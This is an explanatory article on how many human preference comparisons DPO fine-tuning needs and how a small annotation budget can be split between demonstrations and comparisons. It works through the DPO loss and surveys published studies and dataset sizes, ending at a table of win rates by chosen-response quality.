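# How much data preference-based fine-tuning needs, and what a small annotation budget can do

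## What data does preference-based fine-tuning use?

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model. It uses judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and adjusts the model to make text like the preferred responses more likely. The approach suits qualities that are hard to specify but that most people can recognise when comparing two responses, such as a helpful tone. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the roots of the idea to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

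Each judgement of this kind is called a *comparison* and is recorded as a *preference pair*: a prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. In the systems that made the method famous, people did the comparing. Their time is expensive, so the number of pairs a model needs affects who can afford to train one. The most widely used way to train on a fixed set of pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

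### From a prompt to a preference pair

A language model starts out as a *base model*, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave this mismatch as their reason for training further. Their paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT.

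The usual next step is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). People write good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the model's probability of producing those answers, token by token. A *demonstration* is a prompt with one good answer to imitate. Demonstrations are slow to write and don't show the model what to avoid. Comparisons include a worse answer, and they are faster to make because, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

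Suppose the prompt asks for a one-line notice that the library closes at six on Friday. The developers run the SFT model on it twice. The model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it computes, so the two runs usually give different texts. One run produces "The library closes at 6 p.m. this Friday." The other greets the library's valued patrons, gives the same closing time and thanks everybody for their understanding. A labeller reads both and picks the short notice, which completes the preference pair. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for a free software tool that does this kind of training, gives a shorter example, with the prompt "The sky is", the chosen response "blue." and the rejected response "green."

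Both library notices are accurate, but the short one is chosen because it does what the prompt asked. Lambert stresses that "chosen" only means better than the alternative shown, so a pair can still be worth training on when both responses are right or both are wrong. Lambert also says that labellers often mark the strength of a preference on a five- or eight-point scale. Developers commonly keep only which response won, so slight and overwhelming preferences are recorded the same way.

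About 40 contractors labelled the data for InstructGPT. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues had them rank four to nine responses to a prompt at once. Ranking four responses yields six comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. Comparisons from the same ranking are not independent, so when the team shuffled them all into one dataset as separate examples, the model they were training overfitted after a single pass. The labels were also noisy. Each recorded one person's opinion on one occasion, and two of the trained labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

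### The older route: a reward model and reinforcement learning

Before DPO, the standard way to use comparisons was *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers start with SFT, then train a *reward model*, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model to write responses that score well.

The labellers never supply a score, only choices. To get from choices to scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$:

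$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to that prompt, $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores are each preferred half the time. A one-point gap gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a three-point gap gives it a 95% chance. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

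Training the reward model means finding scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. In a test with InstructGPT's labellers, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by people whose comparisons they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by other labellers. The labellers agreed with each other about as often, so the reward models probably had little more to learn from their choices.

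In the last step the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the language model towards whatever scored well. Left alone, this process can drift into text that gets high scores and reads badly, because the scores are only trustworthy for text similar to what the labellers compared. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the *reference model*, and charge a penalty for moving away from it. The full objective is to maximise

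$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over prompts and over the model's own responses, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training (with weights $\theta$), $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie, and $\beta$ sets the price of distance.

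Results are usually reported as a *win rate*, the share of test prompts on which judges prefer a model's response to a fixed alternative. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3, its base model, 85% of the time. The figure was 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples, so a win rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the model was compared with.

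RLHF is awkward to run, however, because it requires several large networks at once and the language model has to keep generating text throughout training.

### How DPO does without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues started from the same objective and noticed that the reward model was, mathematically, a detour. For any scoring function $r$, the model that best satisfies the objective has a known form:

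$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the score, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ requires summing over every possible response to the prompt, which is infeasible in practice, so for a long time the formula was of little direct use.

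The same equation also runs backwards. Solving it for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\ell^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \text{where} \quad \ell^*(y) = \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

so the score of a response is, apart from the term with $Z(x)$, a measure of how much more likely the best model makes it than the reference model does. The term with $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone and is the same for both responses in a pair. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two scores. Subtract one from the other and the uncomputable term disappears.

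What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can report. Asking, as before, for the recorded choices to be as probable as possible gives the DPO loss for one pair, which the training then averages over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big( \beta\,\big[\ell_\theta(y_c) - \ell_\theta(y_r)\big] \Big), \qquad \text{where} \quad \ell_\theta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

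The chosen response is $y_c$ and the rejected one is $y_r$. The fraction is the probability that the model in training gives a response, divided by the probability that the reference model gives it. Its logarithm, $\ell_\theta(y)$, is the response's *log-ratio*, which is zero when the response's probability hasn't changed since training began. The comparison with the reference matters because raw probabilities depend heavily on length. The long library notice has many more tokens than the short one, so any model gives it a far smaller probability, however good or bad it is. The number $\beta$ is the coefficient in the RLHF objective that penalizes distance from the reference model, and its default in Hugging Face's tool is 0.1.

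Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on models of up to 6 billion parameters. When summarising posts from the discussion site Reddit, DPO had a win rate of about 61% against human-written summaries, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. GPT-4 was the *judge model*, a language model that decides which of two responses is better. Developers use judge models to evaluate finished models, as here, and also to label training pairs, a practice known as AI feedback.

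The team checked GPT-4's judgements against those of human volunteers. When comparing DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, people preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time when the instructions asked only which summary was better, and 54% when they also asked which was more concise. Changing the instructions turned a narrow loss for DPO into a narrow win, which is a reason for caution about win rates in general. On single judgements, GPT-4 with the second wording agreed with people 67% of the time, and people agreed with each other 65% of the time.

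Lambert reports in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that several later comparisons, some using identical data, found that reinforcement learning performed slightly better than DPO. Developers still used DPO, including for Meta's Llama 3 Instruct, because it is simple and lets them try new data quickly. Lambert thinks the choice among DPO and its variants matters far less than the starting model and the data.

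### One pair, worked through

In the library notices example with $\beta = 0.1$, the model in training and the reference model are identical before the first step. Both log-ratios are therefore zero, so the margin inside the brackets is zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2$, or about 0.693.

Partway through training, the short notice's log-ratio has risen to +2 and the long notice's has fallen to −3. The model is now about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce the short notice ($e^2$), and about a twentieth as likely to produce the long one ($e^{-3}$). The log-ratios differ by 5, so multiplying by $\beta$ gives a scaled margin of 0.5, and the loss has fallen to about 0.474.

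The gradient, which is the direction and size of the next adjustment to the model's weights, raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. It is multiplied by a factor of $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is 0.5 at the start of training and about 0.378 at a margin of 0.5. The factor shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs that the model already orders correctly have less effect than pairs it orders wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the model could degenerate.

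| Situation | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Scaled margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Later in training | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| Wrong order | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| Both responses less likely | −5 | −10 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |

The larger $\beta$ is, the sooner a pair stops having much effect on training. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same log-ratios of +2 and −3 would give a margin of 2.5 and a weight of only 0.076. The pair would have little further effect, and the model would stay closer to its starting point.

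In the bottom row of the table, the model gives the *chosen* notice about 150 times less probability than at the start, yet the loss is the same as in the healthy case because it depends only on the gap. Lambert's *Lecture 6* shows a real run of a 1-billion-parameter model in which the gap widens while the chosen responses become less likely. According to Hugging Face, DPO typically works by making rejected responses less likely rather than making chosen ones more likely. Because probabilities sum to one, whatever both responses lose must go to other text, which no labeller has reviewed.

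### What this means for the data

DPO removes the reward model and the need to generate text during training. It does not remove the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues could demonstrate their method without commissioning a new set of human comparisons to train on, but only because others had already paid for some: the summary preferences came from an earlier OpenAI project and the dialogue preferences from Anthropic. (For a third task, writing positive film reviews, an automatic sentiment classifier did the labelling.)

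The team also tried training the model to imitate only the chosen responses, but on the summaries this did not do significantly better than the SFT model. At least on that task, the useful information was in the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses.

DPO uses human labels less efficiently than RLHF in one respect. In RLHF, a trained reward model can score any number of new responses without further labelling. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage, for example, used 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. DPO trains only on labelled pairs, so unlabelled prompts and responses that nobody compared contribute nothing to the loss.

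Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that if an excellent response lies outside the range of responses that the pairs come from, a DPO step leaves its probability unchanged. This doesn't strictly hold for a real network, because all responses share the same weights, so a step on one pair also changes the probabilities of text that appears in no pair. Some of these changes can be useful. InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages even though its data were over 96% English (it was trained by reinforcement learning, so the parallel with DPO is loose). But the DPO loss doesn't steer these changes towards good text. If every library notice in the pairs is stiff and formal, the training can teach the model to prefer the least stiff of them, but a warm and natural notice will become more likely only by luck.

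The DPO paper includes a rough test of whether preference data transfers across domains. Rafailov and colleagues gave news articles to a DPO model trained on Reddit summaries. Its win rate against the reference summaries was 36%, compared with about 61% on Reddit posts. The PPO model's win rate dropped further, from 57% to 26%. The reference summaries for the news articles came from a different source, so the drops cannot be attributed entirely to unfamiliar material. They still suggest that pairs from one domain do not simply carry over to another.

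The same reasoning explains why developers care where the responses come from. *On-policy data* are preference pairs whose responses come from the model in training or a close relative of it. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model that acts.) If the responses come from an unrelated model, the model in training may almost never write either one, and correcting their relative odds then has little effect on what it does write. When Rafailov and colleagues had to work with dialogues from an unknown model, they first fine-tuned their own model on the chosen responses, to make it more likely to write such text, and then ran DPO.

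Lambert says the two main difficulties with preference data today are the cost and trouble of collecting it and the need for on-policy pairs. He concedes that this need is not well documented, though he cites some research supporting it. If he is right, a free public dataset is an imperfect substitute for one's own pairs, and pairs that a group has paid for lose some of their value each time it moves to a new model.

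### The cost of the training itself

Computing used to be the other large obstacle, but it is now a much smaller one. DPO in its simplest form keeps two models in memory, the model being trained and a reference model. The reference model never changes, so one can compute its probabilities for the whole dataset before training and then unload it. According to Lambert, this halves peak memory.

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which works with both SFT and DPO, gives a bigger saving. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA freezes these weights and adds a correction to each selected matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and only these are trained. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts almost 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with thin matrices of width 8 adjusts about 65,500. On the largest version of GPT-3, with 175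 billion parameters, *LoRA* (2021) reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and a third of the graphics memory, with quality on a par with full fine-tuning or better on the models tested. LoRA also suits DPO because the frozen weights without the correction are the reference model, so there is no need to store a second copy.

Hugging Face's tool needs only one extra setting to train this way, and the model in its examples has 0.6 billion parameters. A small group with a modest graphics card can therefore often manage the training run, but it has to find money for the preference pairs.

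## How many comparisons does DPO need?

The cost of annotation depends on how many preference pairs a model needs, which depends on what the model has to learn from them. A model might only have to learn that people prefer shorter replies, but a good general assistant has to learn many preferences, some of which apply only to certain kinds of prompt.

### Settling a single preference

Suppose a library wants to know whether its readers prefer short notices to long ones, and asks each labeller to compare one of each. If readers in general favour short notices by 60 to 40, a small sample can easily mislead. In a sample of ten comparisons, most labellers will choose the long notice about one time in six, and the result will be a tie about one time in five.

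A standard formula gives the number of independent comparisons that it takes to tell a real preference from an even split:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.25} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

Here $p$ is the true share of readers who prefer the short notice. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the preference if it exists. Detecting a 75–25 preference takes about 30 comparisons, a 60–40 preference about 190, a 55–45 preference about 780 and a 52–48 preference about 4,900. Halving the distance from an even split roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Labelling mistakes push the observed split towards even, so in practice it takes more comparisons than these.

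DPO adjusts the model slightly with every pair, without first testing for statistical significance, and a signal that is right 60% of the time is still useful. The figures are therefore not a minimum for training, but they do roughly show how little a few dozen pairs can establish.

They apply more directly to testing the finished model. A win rate measured on 500 prompts can reliably distinguish a 56–44 advantage from no advantage, but not a much smaller one. A group that trains on 300 pairs and hopes for a 55% win rate would need more than twice as many judgements as training pairs to show that the training had helped.

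### From one preference to many

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows how the error shrinks when there are many preferences to learn at once. The analysis assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the score of a response is a weighted sum of $d$ features. In a language model, the features are the numbers that the pretrained network computes just before its last layer, though one can think of them as properties like length or formality. The features stay fixed, and training learns only the weights.

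They consider the usual way to train a reward model, known as maximum likelihood. With $n$ comparisons, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, its error satisfies

$$\|\hat{\theta} - \theta^\star\|_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\theta^\star$ stands for the true weights, $\hat{\theta}$ for the estimated ones and $C$ for a constant. Leaving the small logarithm aside, the error falls with the square root of $d/n$. Ten times as many comparisons cut the bound by a factor of about 3.2, and halving it takes four times as many.

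The $d$ in this formula counts features, not the network's parameters, which helps explain why preference training works at all. A model with 8 billion parameters may have only 4,096 features before its last layer. If $d$ had to be 8 billion, the same bound would require about two million times as many comparisons. Pretraining has already taught the network to distinguish a curt sentence from a courteous one, so the comparisons only have to show which one people prefer. A model should therefore need more comparisons where it had little pretraining data, such as in a language that rarely appeared there, because it may lack the relevant features.

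The subscript $\Sigma$ means that errors count only along directions in which the compared responses differed. If the two notices in every pair had the same length, the data would contain no information about how length affects preference, and the weight on length could be badly wrong without affecting the bound. More pairs of the same sort would not help. The comparisons have to include the differences that the trained model will later have to choose between, a requirement statisticians call *coverage*.

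A good fit to the comparisons doesn't guarantee a good model. A response that wins its only comparison by chance can get an inflated score, since nothing in the data counts against it, and a model trained to maximize the score will choose it. Zhu and colleagues prove that for every sample size there are cases in which such a model falls short of the best possible score by at least 0.1 on average. They correct for this by lowering the scores of responses that resemble little in the data. With that correction and adequate coverage, the shortfall shrinks at the same square-root rate as the error. They note that penalizing the model for moving away from the reference model, as InstructGPT does, is one way to apply such a correction. DPO includes a version of this penalty through $\beta$.

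Zhu and colleagues also found that splitting a ranking into separate pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, wastes some of the information in it. Fitting the whole ranking at once gives a more precise estimate from the same labels.

The theory doesn't give a specific number of comparisons to collect. Its bound has an unspecified constant and assumes fixed features, but DPO changes the features because it adjusts the inside of the network as well as the last layer. The theory does explain why returns diminish and why the number of parameters is a poor guide to the number of comparisons needed.

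### How large preference datasets are

Published datasets are a more practical guide, at least to what well-funded developers choose to collect. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 40,476 human-labelled pairs from the chip company NVIDIA, more than four times the size of its predecessor. Both sets are for training general assistants. At least three people judged each pair in the newer set, so it took more than 120,000 judgements.

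General-purpose runs on synthetic data can be larger. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) adapted the DPO data for a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an openly documented model. Training ran for 1,000 steps with 128 pairs in each, which makes 128,000 pairs if no pair was repeated. No person or judge model labelled these pairs, and the response from the larger of two models counted as the chosen one.

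Preference datasets for a single task tend to be smaller. For example, *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) used a synthetic set of about 16,600 pairs of solutions to grade-school maths problems.

| Dataset or run | Purpose | Preference pairs | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | General assistant, English | 9,125 | 3–5 people per pair |
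| HelpSteer3-Preference | General assistant | 40,476 | 3–5 people per pair |
| of which general prompts | | 18,638 | |
| of which code | | 8,857 | |
| of which 13 languages other than English | | 8,063 | |
| of which science and mathematics | | 4,918 | |
| OLMo 2 run, 1 billion parameters | General assistant | Up to 128,000 | Size of the model that wrote each response |
| Grade-school maths | One task | About 16,600 | GPT-4o |

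A large preference dataset can contain few comparisons in a given language. Indonesian makes up 2.1% of the multilingual portion of HelpSteer3-Preference, or about 170 pairs. That would barely be enough to establish one 60–40 preference among Indonesian speakers, let alone cover everything they might want from an assistant. The model can probably transfer some of what it learns from the other languages, but it can't learn from them which tastes are particular to Indonesian.

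### Demonstrations or comparisons?

With a small budget, the first decision is how much to spend on demonstrations and how much on comparisons. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, studied this choice in more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs. Their budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, each either a demonstration or a preference pair. At each budget, demonstrations made up all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of the examples. They trained with SFT first, then DPO.

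The main models were the base versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, and the team repeated the experiments on smaller models. The four tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving grade-school maths problems. GPT-4o judged the summaries and the helpful answers against reference texts, on 500 test prompts each. The other two tasks have automatic checks. Within each task, the demonstrations and the pairs were either both human-made or both synthetic, so that a difference in origin would not distort the result.

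Below 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. The best share of comparisons rose as the budget grew. The split could matter more than the size of the budget. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples (1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons) did about as well as 20,000 examples (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons). In maths, however, even the best split brought only a modest gain over demonstrations alone.

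Demonstrations help more than comparisons when examples are scarce, probably because each demonstration shows every token of a good answer, while the label on a pair gives at most one bit of information about which text was better. As demonstrations accumulate, each new one helps less, and comparisons become worthwhile.

These results assume that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues also simulated other prices, with a demonstration costing anywhere from a fifth as much as a comparison to ten times as much. Under most of these prices, it was worth buying some demonstrations first and then spending mainly on comparisons. Spending more heavily on demonstrations made sense only for small budgets, or when a demonstration was much cheaper than a comparison.

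The threshold of 1,000 is the study's most useful number for a group with little money, but its scope is limited. All runs used LoRA and models under 10 billion parameters, and the training data closely matched the test. More importantly, every run started from a base model. Many small groups start instead from an open model already trained to follow instructions, so someone else has paid for most of the demonstrations. Comparisons may be worthwhile for these groups at a smaller budget, though the study didn't test this.

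### The cold start

When Raghavendra and colleagues applied DPO directly to base models, without any demonstrations, the smaller models improved little or not at all on any task. Larger ones eventually got better at summaries and at following instructions, but made only modest progress in maths. The team calls this the *cold-start problem*.

For example, one of their test questions asks for the price of a pair of boots. A shopper can buy either the boots or two pairs of heels that together cost five dollars less. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other twice as much, so the correct answer is $104. The base model answered $200 without showing any working. After DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, it produced numbered steps, but from the fourth onwards it repeated the same false statement. A model trained on only 1,000 demonstrations got every step right except the last, where it subtracted the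 five dollars instead of adding them. A model trained on 1,000 demonstrations and then 9,000 preference pairs answered correctly.

The average length of 50 answers is consistent with this. The base model's answers averaged 289 characters, and the training examples averaged 457. DPO alone raised the model's average to 568, much of it rambling, while training on both demonstrations and pairs brought it to 446. DPO alone had taught the model that longer, step-like answers were better, but not how to write a good one.

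The DPO loss helps explain this. The reference model here was a base model that often answered maths questions with a bare number, so it was unlikely to produce step-by-step solutions. $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss penalises moving away from the reference model, and lowering it did improve the maths results slightly. A short course of SFT makes good answers fairly likely under the reference model, and DPO can then increase the probability of the better ones relative to the others.

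Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations was enough to raise maths performance by 15 to 20% compared with DPO alone. The benefit was more gradual for instruction following, which depends more on style. Kahneman-Tversky optimization, a related method that learns from responses marked as good or bad, showed the same pattern.

The maths experiment may exaggerate the problem because its pairs came from a Llama model that had already trained on 1,000 maths demonstrations. The pairs were close to on-policy data for a model after SFT, but far from what a base model would write. Some of the benefit of the initial SFT may come from this closer match. A team that generated pairs from its own base model might see a smaller benefit from SFT, although a base model that answers with bare numbers would give labellers few answers worth choosing.

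The cold start also does not occur in every case. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. DPO alone reached 89.5% accuracy, against 89.9% for SFT alone. The task has only two possible answers, and each pair sets the right one against the wrong one. Telling the model which answer is worse therefore also tells it which is correct, so it has no unfamiliar style to learn.

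### Finding the split on a small model

Raghavendra and colleagues found the best split by trying all five at every budget, which few groups would do with a large model. Wang, Verma and colleagues asked whether a small model could be used to find the best split for a large one. They reused the same four tasks, with budgets of up to 15,000 examples, and trained models of up to 14 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families.

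The single best split didn't carry over reliably from small models to large ones, but the team found that developers seldom need it. For a developer who will accept 90% of the best achievable result, the acceptable splits on most tasks covered between 55% and 75% of the range from no demonstrations to only demonstrations. These broad ranges carried over much better than the single best split did.

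Their method is to train the smallest model of a family with each of five splits of the budget, find the splits that come within 5 or 10% of the best result, and use the middle of that range. In tests on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the chosen split met the 5% tolerance for the larger model in 94.3% of cases and the 10% tolerance in 97.1%. Dividing the budget in half was riskier. For Llama models on the helpfulness task, an even split met the 5% tolerance only 20% of the time, compared with 95% for the small-model method, and the 10% tolerance 70% of the time, compared with 100%.

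When demonstrations cost two, five or ten times as much as comparisons, the range of acceptable splits generally widened, so the exact division mattered less. When demonstrations cost half as much as comparisons, the range for a 1-billion-parameter model shrank to just one of the tested splits. The team tested this last case only for maths and only on Llama models. The prices in that case represented computing time, since a DPO example takes two to three times as long to process as a demonstration.

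Testing all five splits at the full budget takes a full budget's worth of demonstrations and another full budget's worth of comparisons, so a group that pays people to label would have to buy twice the data before learning how to divide its money. Using a small model for the tests saves only computing time, which is already cheap. Wang, Verma and colleagues put the five test runs at about $2 for a budget of 10,000 examples. The method makes more sense when a public dataset for a similar task can stand in during the search, though they did not test how well a split carries over from one dataset to another.

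A wide range of acceptable splits can also mean that training barely changed the model, which makes every split look nearly as good as the best one. On the helpfulness task, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model scored about 2.0 before any training and 2.3 at the larger budgets. The main analysis also leaves out budgets below 5,000 examples, because results there were noisy and the order of the splits kept changing. For a group with a budget of 500 or 2,000 labels, the older finding that demonstrations come first is still the better guide.

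### Sixty-five pairs, and why small sets overfit

In a second experiment, Feng and Yang tried DPO on far smaller datasets. They gave GPT-2 the first three lines of a Shakespeare sonnet and trained it to write the remaining eleven. In each preference pair, Shakespeare's lines were the chosen response and a continuation by the model was the rejected one, so no labeller had to compare responses.

They built three sets of pairs. The first had 97 pairs from the same 131 sonnets they used for SFT. For the second, they used half the sonnets for SFT and drew 65 pairs from the other half. The third kept those 65 prompts but used up to five rejected continuations for each, which made 325 pairs. They measured the results with chrF, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short character sequences a text shares with the original.

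| Preference pairs | Distinct prompts | Best chrF after DPO | Gain over SFT | Best epoch of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 65 | 41.74 | 0.28 | 4 |
| 97 | 97 | 41.94 | 0.19 | 2 |
| 325 | 65 | 41.46 | 0 | 0 |

With 325 pairs, the model performed best before DPO began (epoch 0 in the table). Feng and Yang attribute this to repeated prompts. Each chosen text appeared several times in every pass, with only the rejected text changing, so the extra pairs put more weight on the same prompts and chosen texts without adding new ones.

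The gains from the smaller sets are too small to prove much. Repeated sampling from one SFT model, with only the random seed changed, gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.28, as large as the biggest gain. The evaluation used only 12 sonnets. The baselines also differ, because the model with 65 pairs had seen only half the sonnets during SFT. It scored 41.74 after DPO, while SFT on all the sonnets without DPO scored about 41.75, judging from the figures for the 97-pair run. Turning half the poems into preference pairs therefore worked no better than using them as demonstrations.

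GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, and the loss function in Feng and Yang's paper omits the reference model, so this was not quite standard DPO. The experiment is weak evidence about what a modern model could do with 65 pairs, but better evidence against enlarging a small dataset by reusing its prompts.

A small set of pairs is hard to learn from because many irrelevant features can seem to explain its labels. Suppose 4,096 features have nothing to do with quality, and each favours the chosen or the rejected response at random in every pair. In a set of 65 pairs, about 280 of these features would favour the chosen response at least 60% of the time by chance, and they would look just like genuine 60–40 preferences. In a set of 1,000 independent pairs, practically none would. A weighted sum of all the features can order almost any set of 4,096 pairs exactly as labelled, even if the labels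 came from coin tosses, so a perfect score on the training pairs is little evidence that a model has learned genuine preferences.

Another difficulty with DPO is that its loss for a pair never reaches zero, so repeated passes keep training the model, if only weakly, to widen the gap between the two responses. Once the model has learned what the pairs have in common, the easiest way to widen the gaps further is to fit peculiarities of the individual texts.

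The damage can come early in training, even in large models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) ran DPO on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and kept whichever version had the lowest loss on held-out data, generally the one after the first pass. Each prompt had four responses, which gave three pairs with the same chosen text. In one setting, the larger model ended its answers by counting upwards or repeating itself, so the researchers raised $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.2 to prevent this.

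The usual precautions are to limit training to one or two passes, use a higher $\beta$, and use labels on new prompts before collecting more responses to old ones. Developers should also hold out some pairs for validation, keeping all pairs that share a prompt in the same split. Validation is much less useful for very small sets, because a tenth of 65 pairs is only six or seven, far too few to detect anything short of collapse.

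Adding pairs can also do harm if they all reward the same behavior. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on growing sets of pairs that rewarded it for resisting misleading arguments. The rate at which the model abandoned correct answers fell at first and soon levelled off, but its willingness to accept valid corrections kept falling as the set grew.

### Ranges by purpose

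For a change of style, such as shorter answers or a warmer tone, several hundred to a few thousand pairs is a reasonable guess. A style preference depends on few features and applies to almost every prompt, and if most people agree on it, each pair also gives a strong signal. But this range comes from the arithmetic above, not from an experiment that located a minimum. With fewer than 1,000 examples, a group that can write good answers in the desired style should probably start with those answers. An experiment that spent equal sums on human and synthetic pairs also found that small human sets can hurt performance.

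The evidence is strongest for a *narrow task* with closely matching training data. A sensible total is 1,000 to 10,000 examples, starting with demonstrations and using a larger share of comparisons as the budget grows. At 5,000 examples, about three quarters can be comparisons. This range is based on hundreds of runs across four tasks and two model families, and later work by Wang, Verma and colleagues is consistent with it above 5,000 examples. The range is less certain for models with more than 14 billion parameters and for groups that start from an instruction-tuned model. A narrow task in an unfamiliar language or a specialist field may also need more examples.

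For *general assistant behaviour*, developers have used tens of thousands of pairs, and more than 100,000 in some synthetic runs. These figures don't show that a smaller set would fail, and the square-root law suggests that the last few tens of thousands of pairs improve the model much less than the first. Wang, Verma and colleagues caution that when broad training data don't closely match the specific task they are used for, results scale less predictably and sometimes get worse as the budget grows. A group that wants a general assistant for its own language can't simply estimate its needs by multiplying the narrow-task range by the number of things the assistant should do.

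## What makes one comparison more useful than another?

The number of preference pairs in a dataset is a poor guide to how much a model will learn from it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored several responses to each prompt. The model beat its SFT version on 78% of test prompts when trained on every pair, and on 84% when trained on only the 64% of pairs the team rated most useful. Training on only the discarded pairs gave a win rate of 64%.

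### The quality of the chosen response

Pan and colleagues work out where DPO ends up if it fits its data perfectly. If $\pi_c$ is the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and $\pi_r$ that of rejected ones, the trained model is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Training makes text more likely if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, their distribution $\pi_r$ cancels with the reference model's distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the trained model reproduces the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues therefore expect the quality of the chosen responses to limit the result. This limit is not strict, because at the usual $\beta$ of 0.1 the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities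 is raised to the power of 10, which exaggerates whatever sets the chosen responses apart.

To test the prediction, they took five responses to each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts and used a reward model to rank them from best to worst. They then ran DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different combinations of these responses. The table gives win rates, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with fixed reference answers.

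| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | | 12.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
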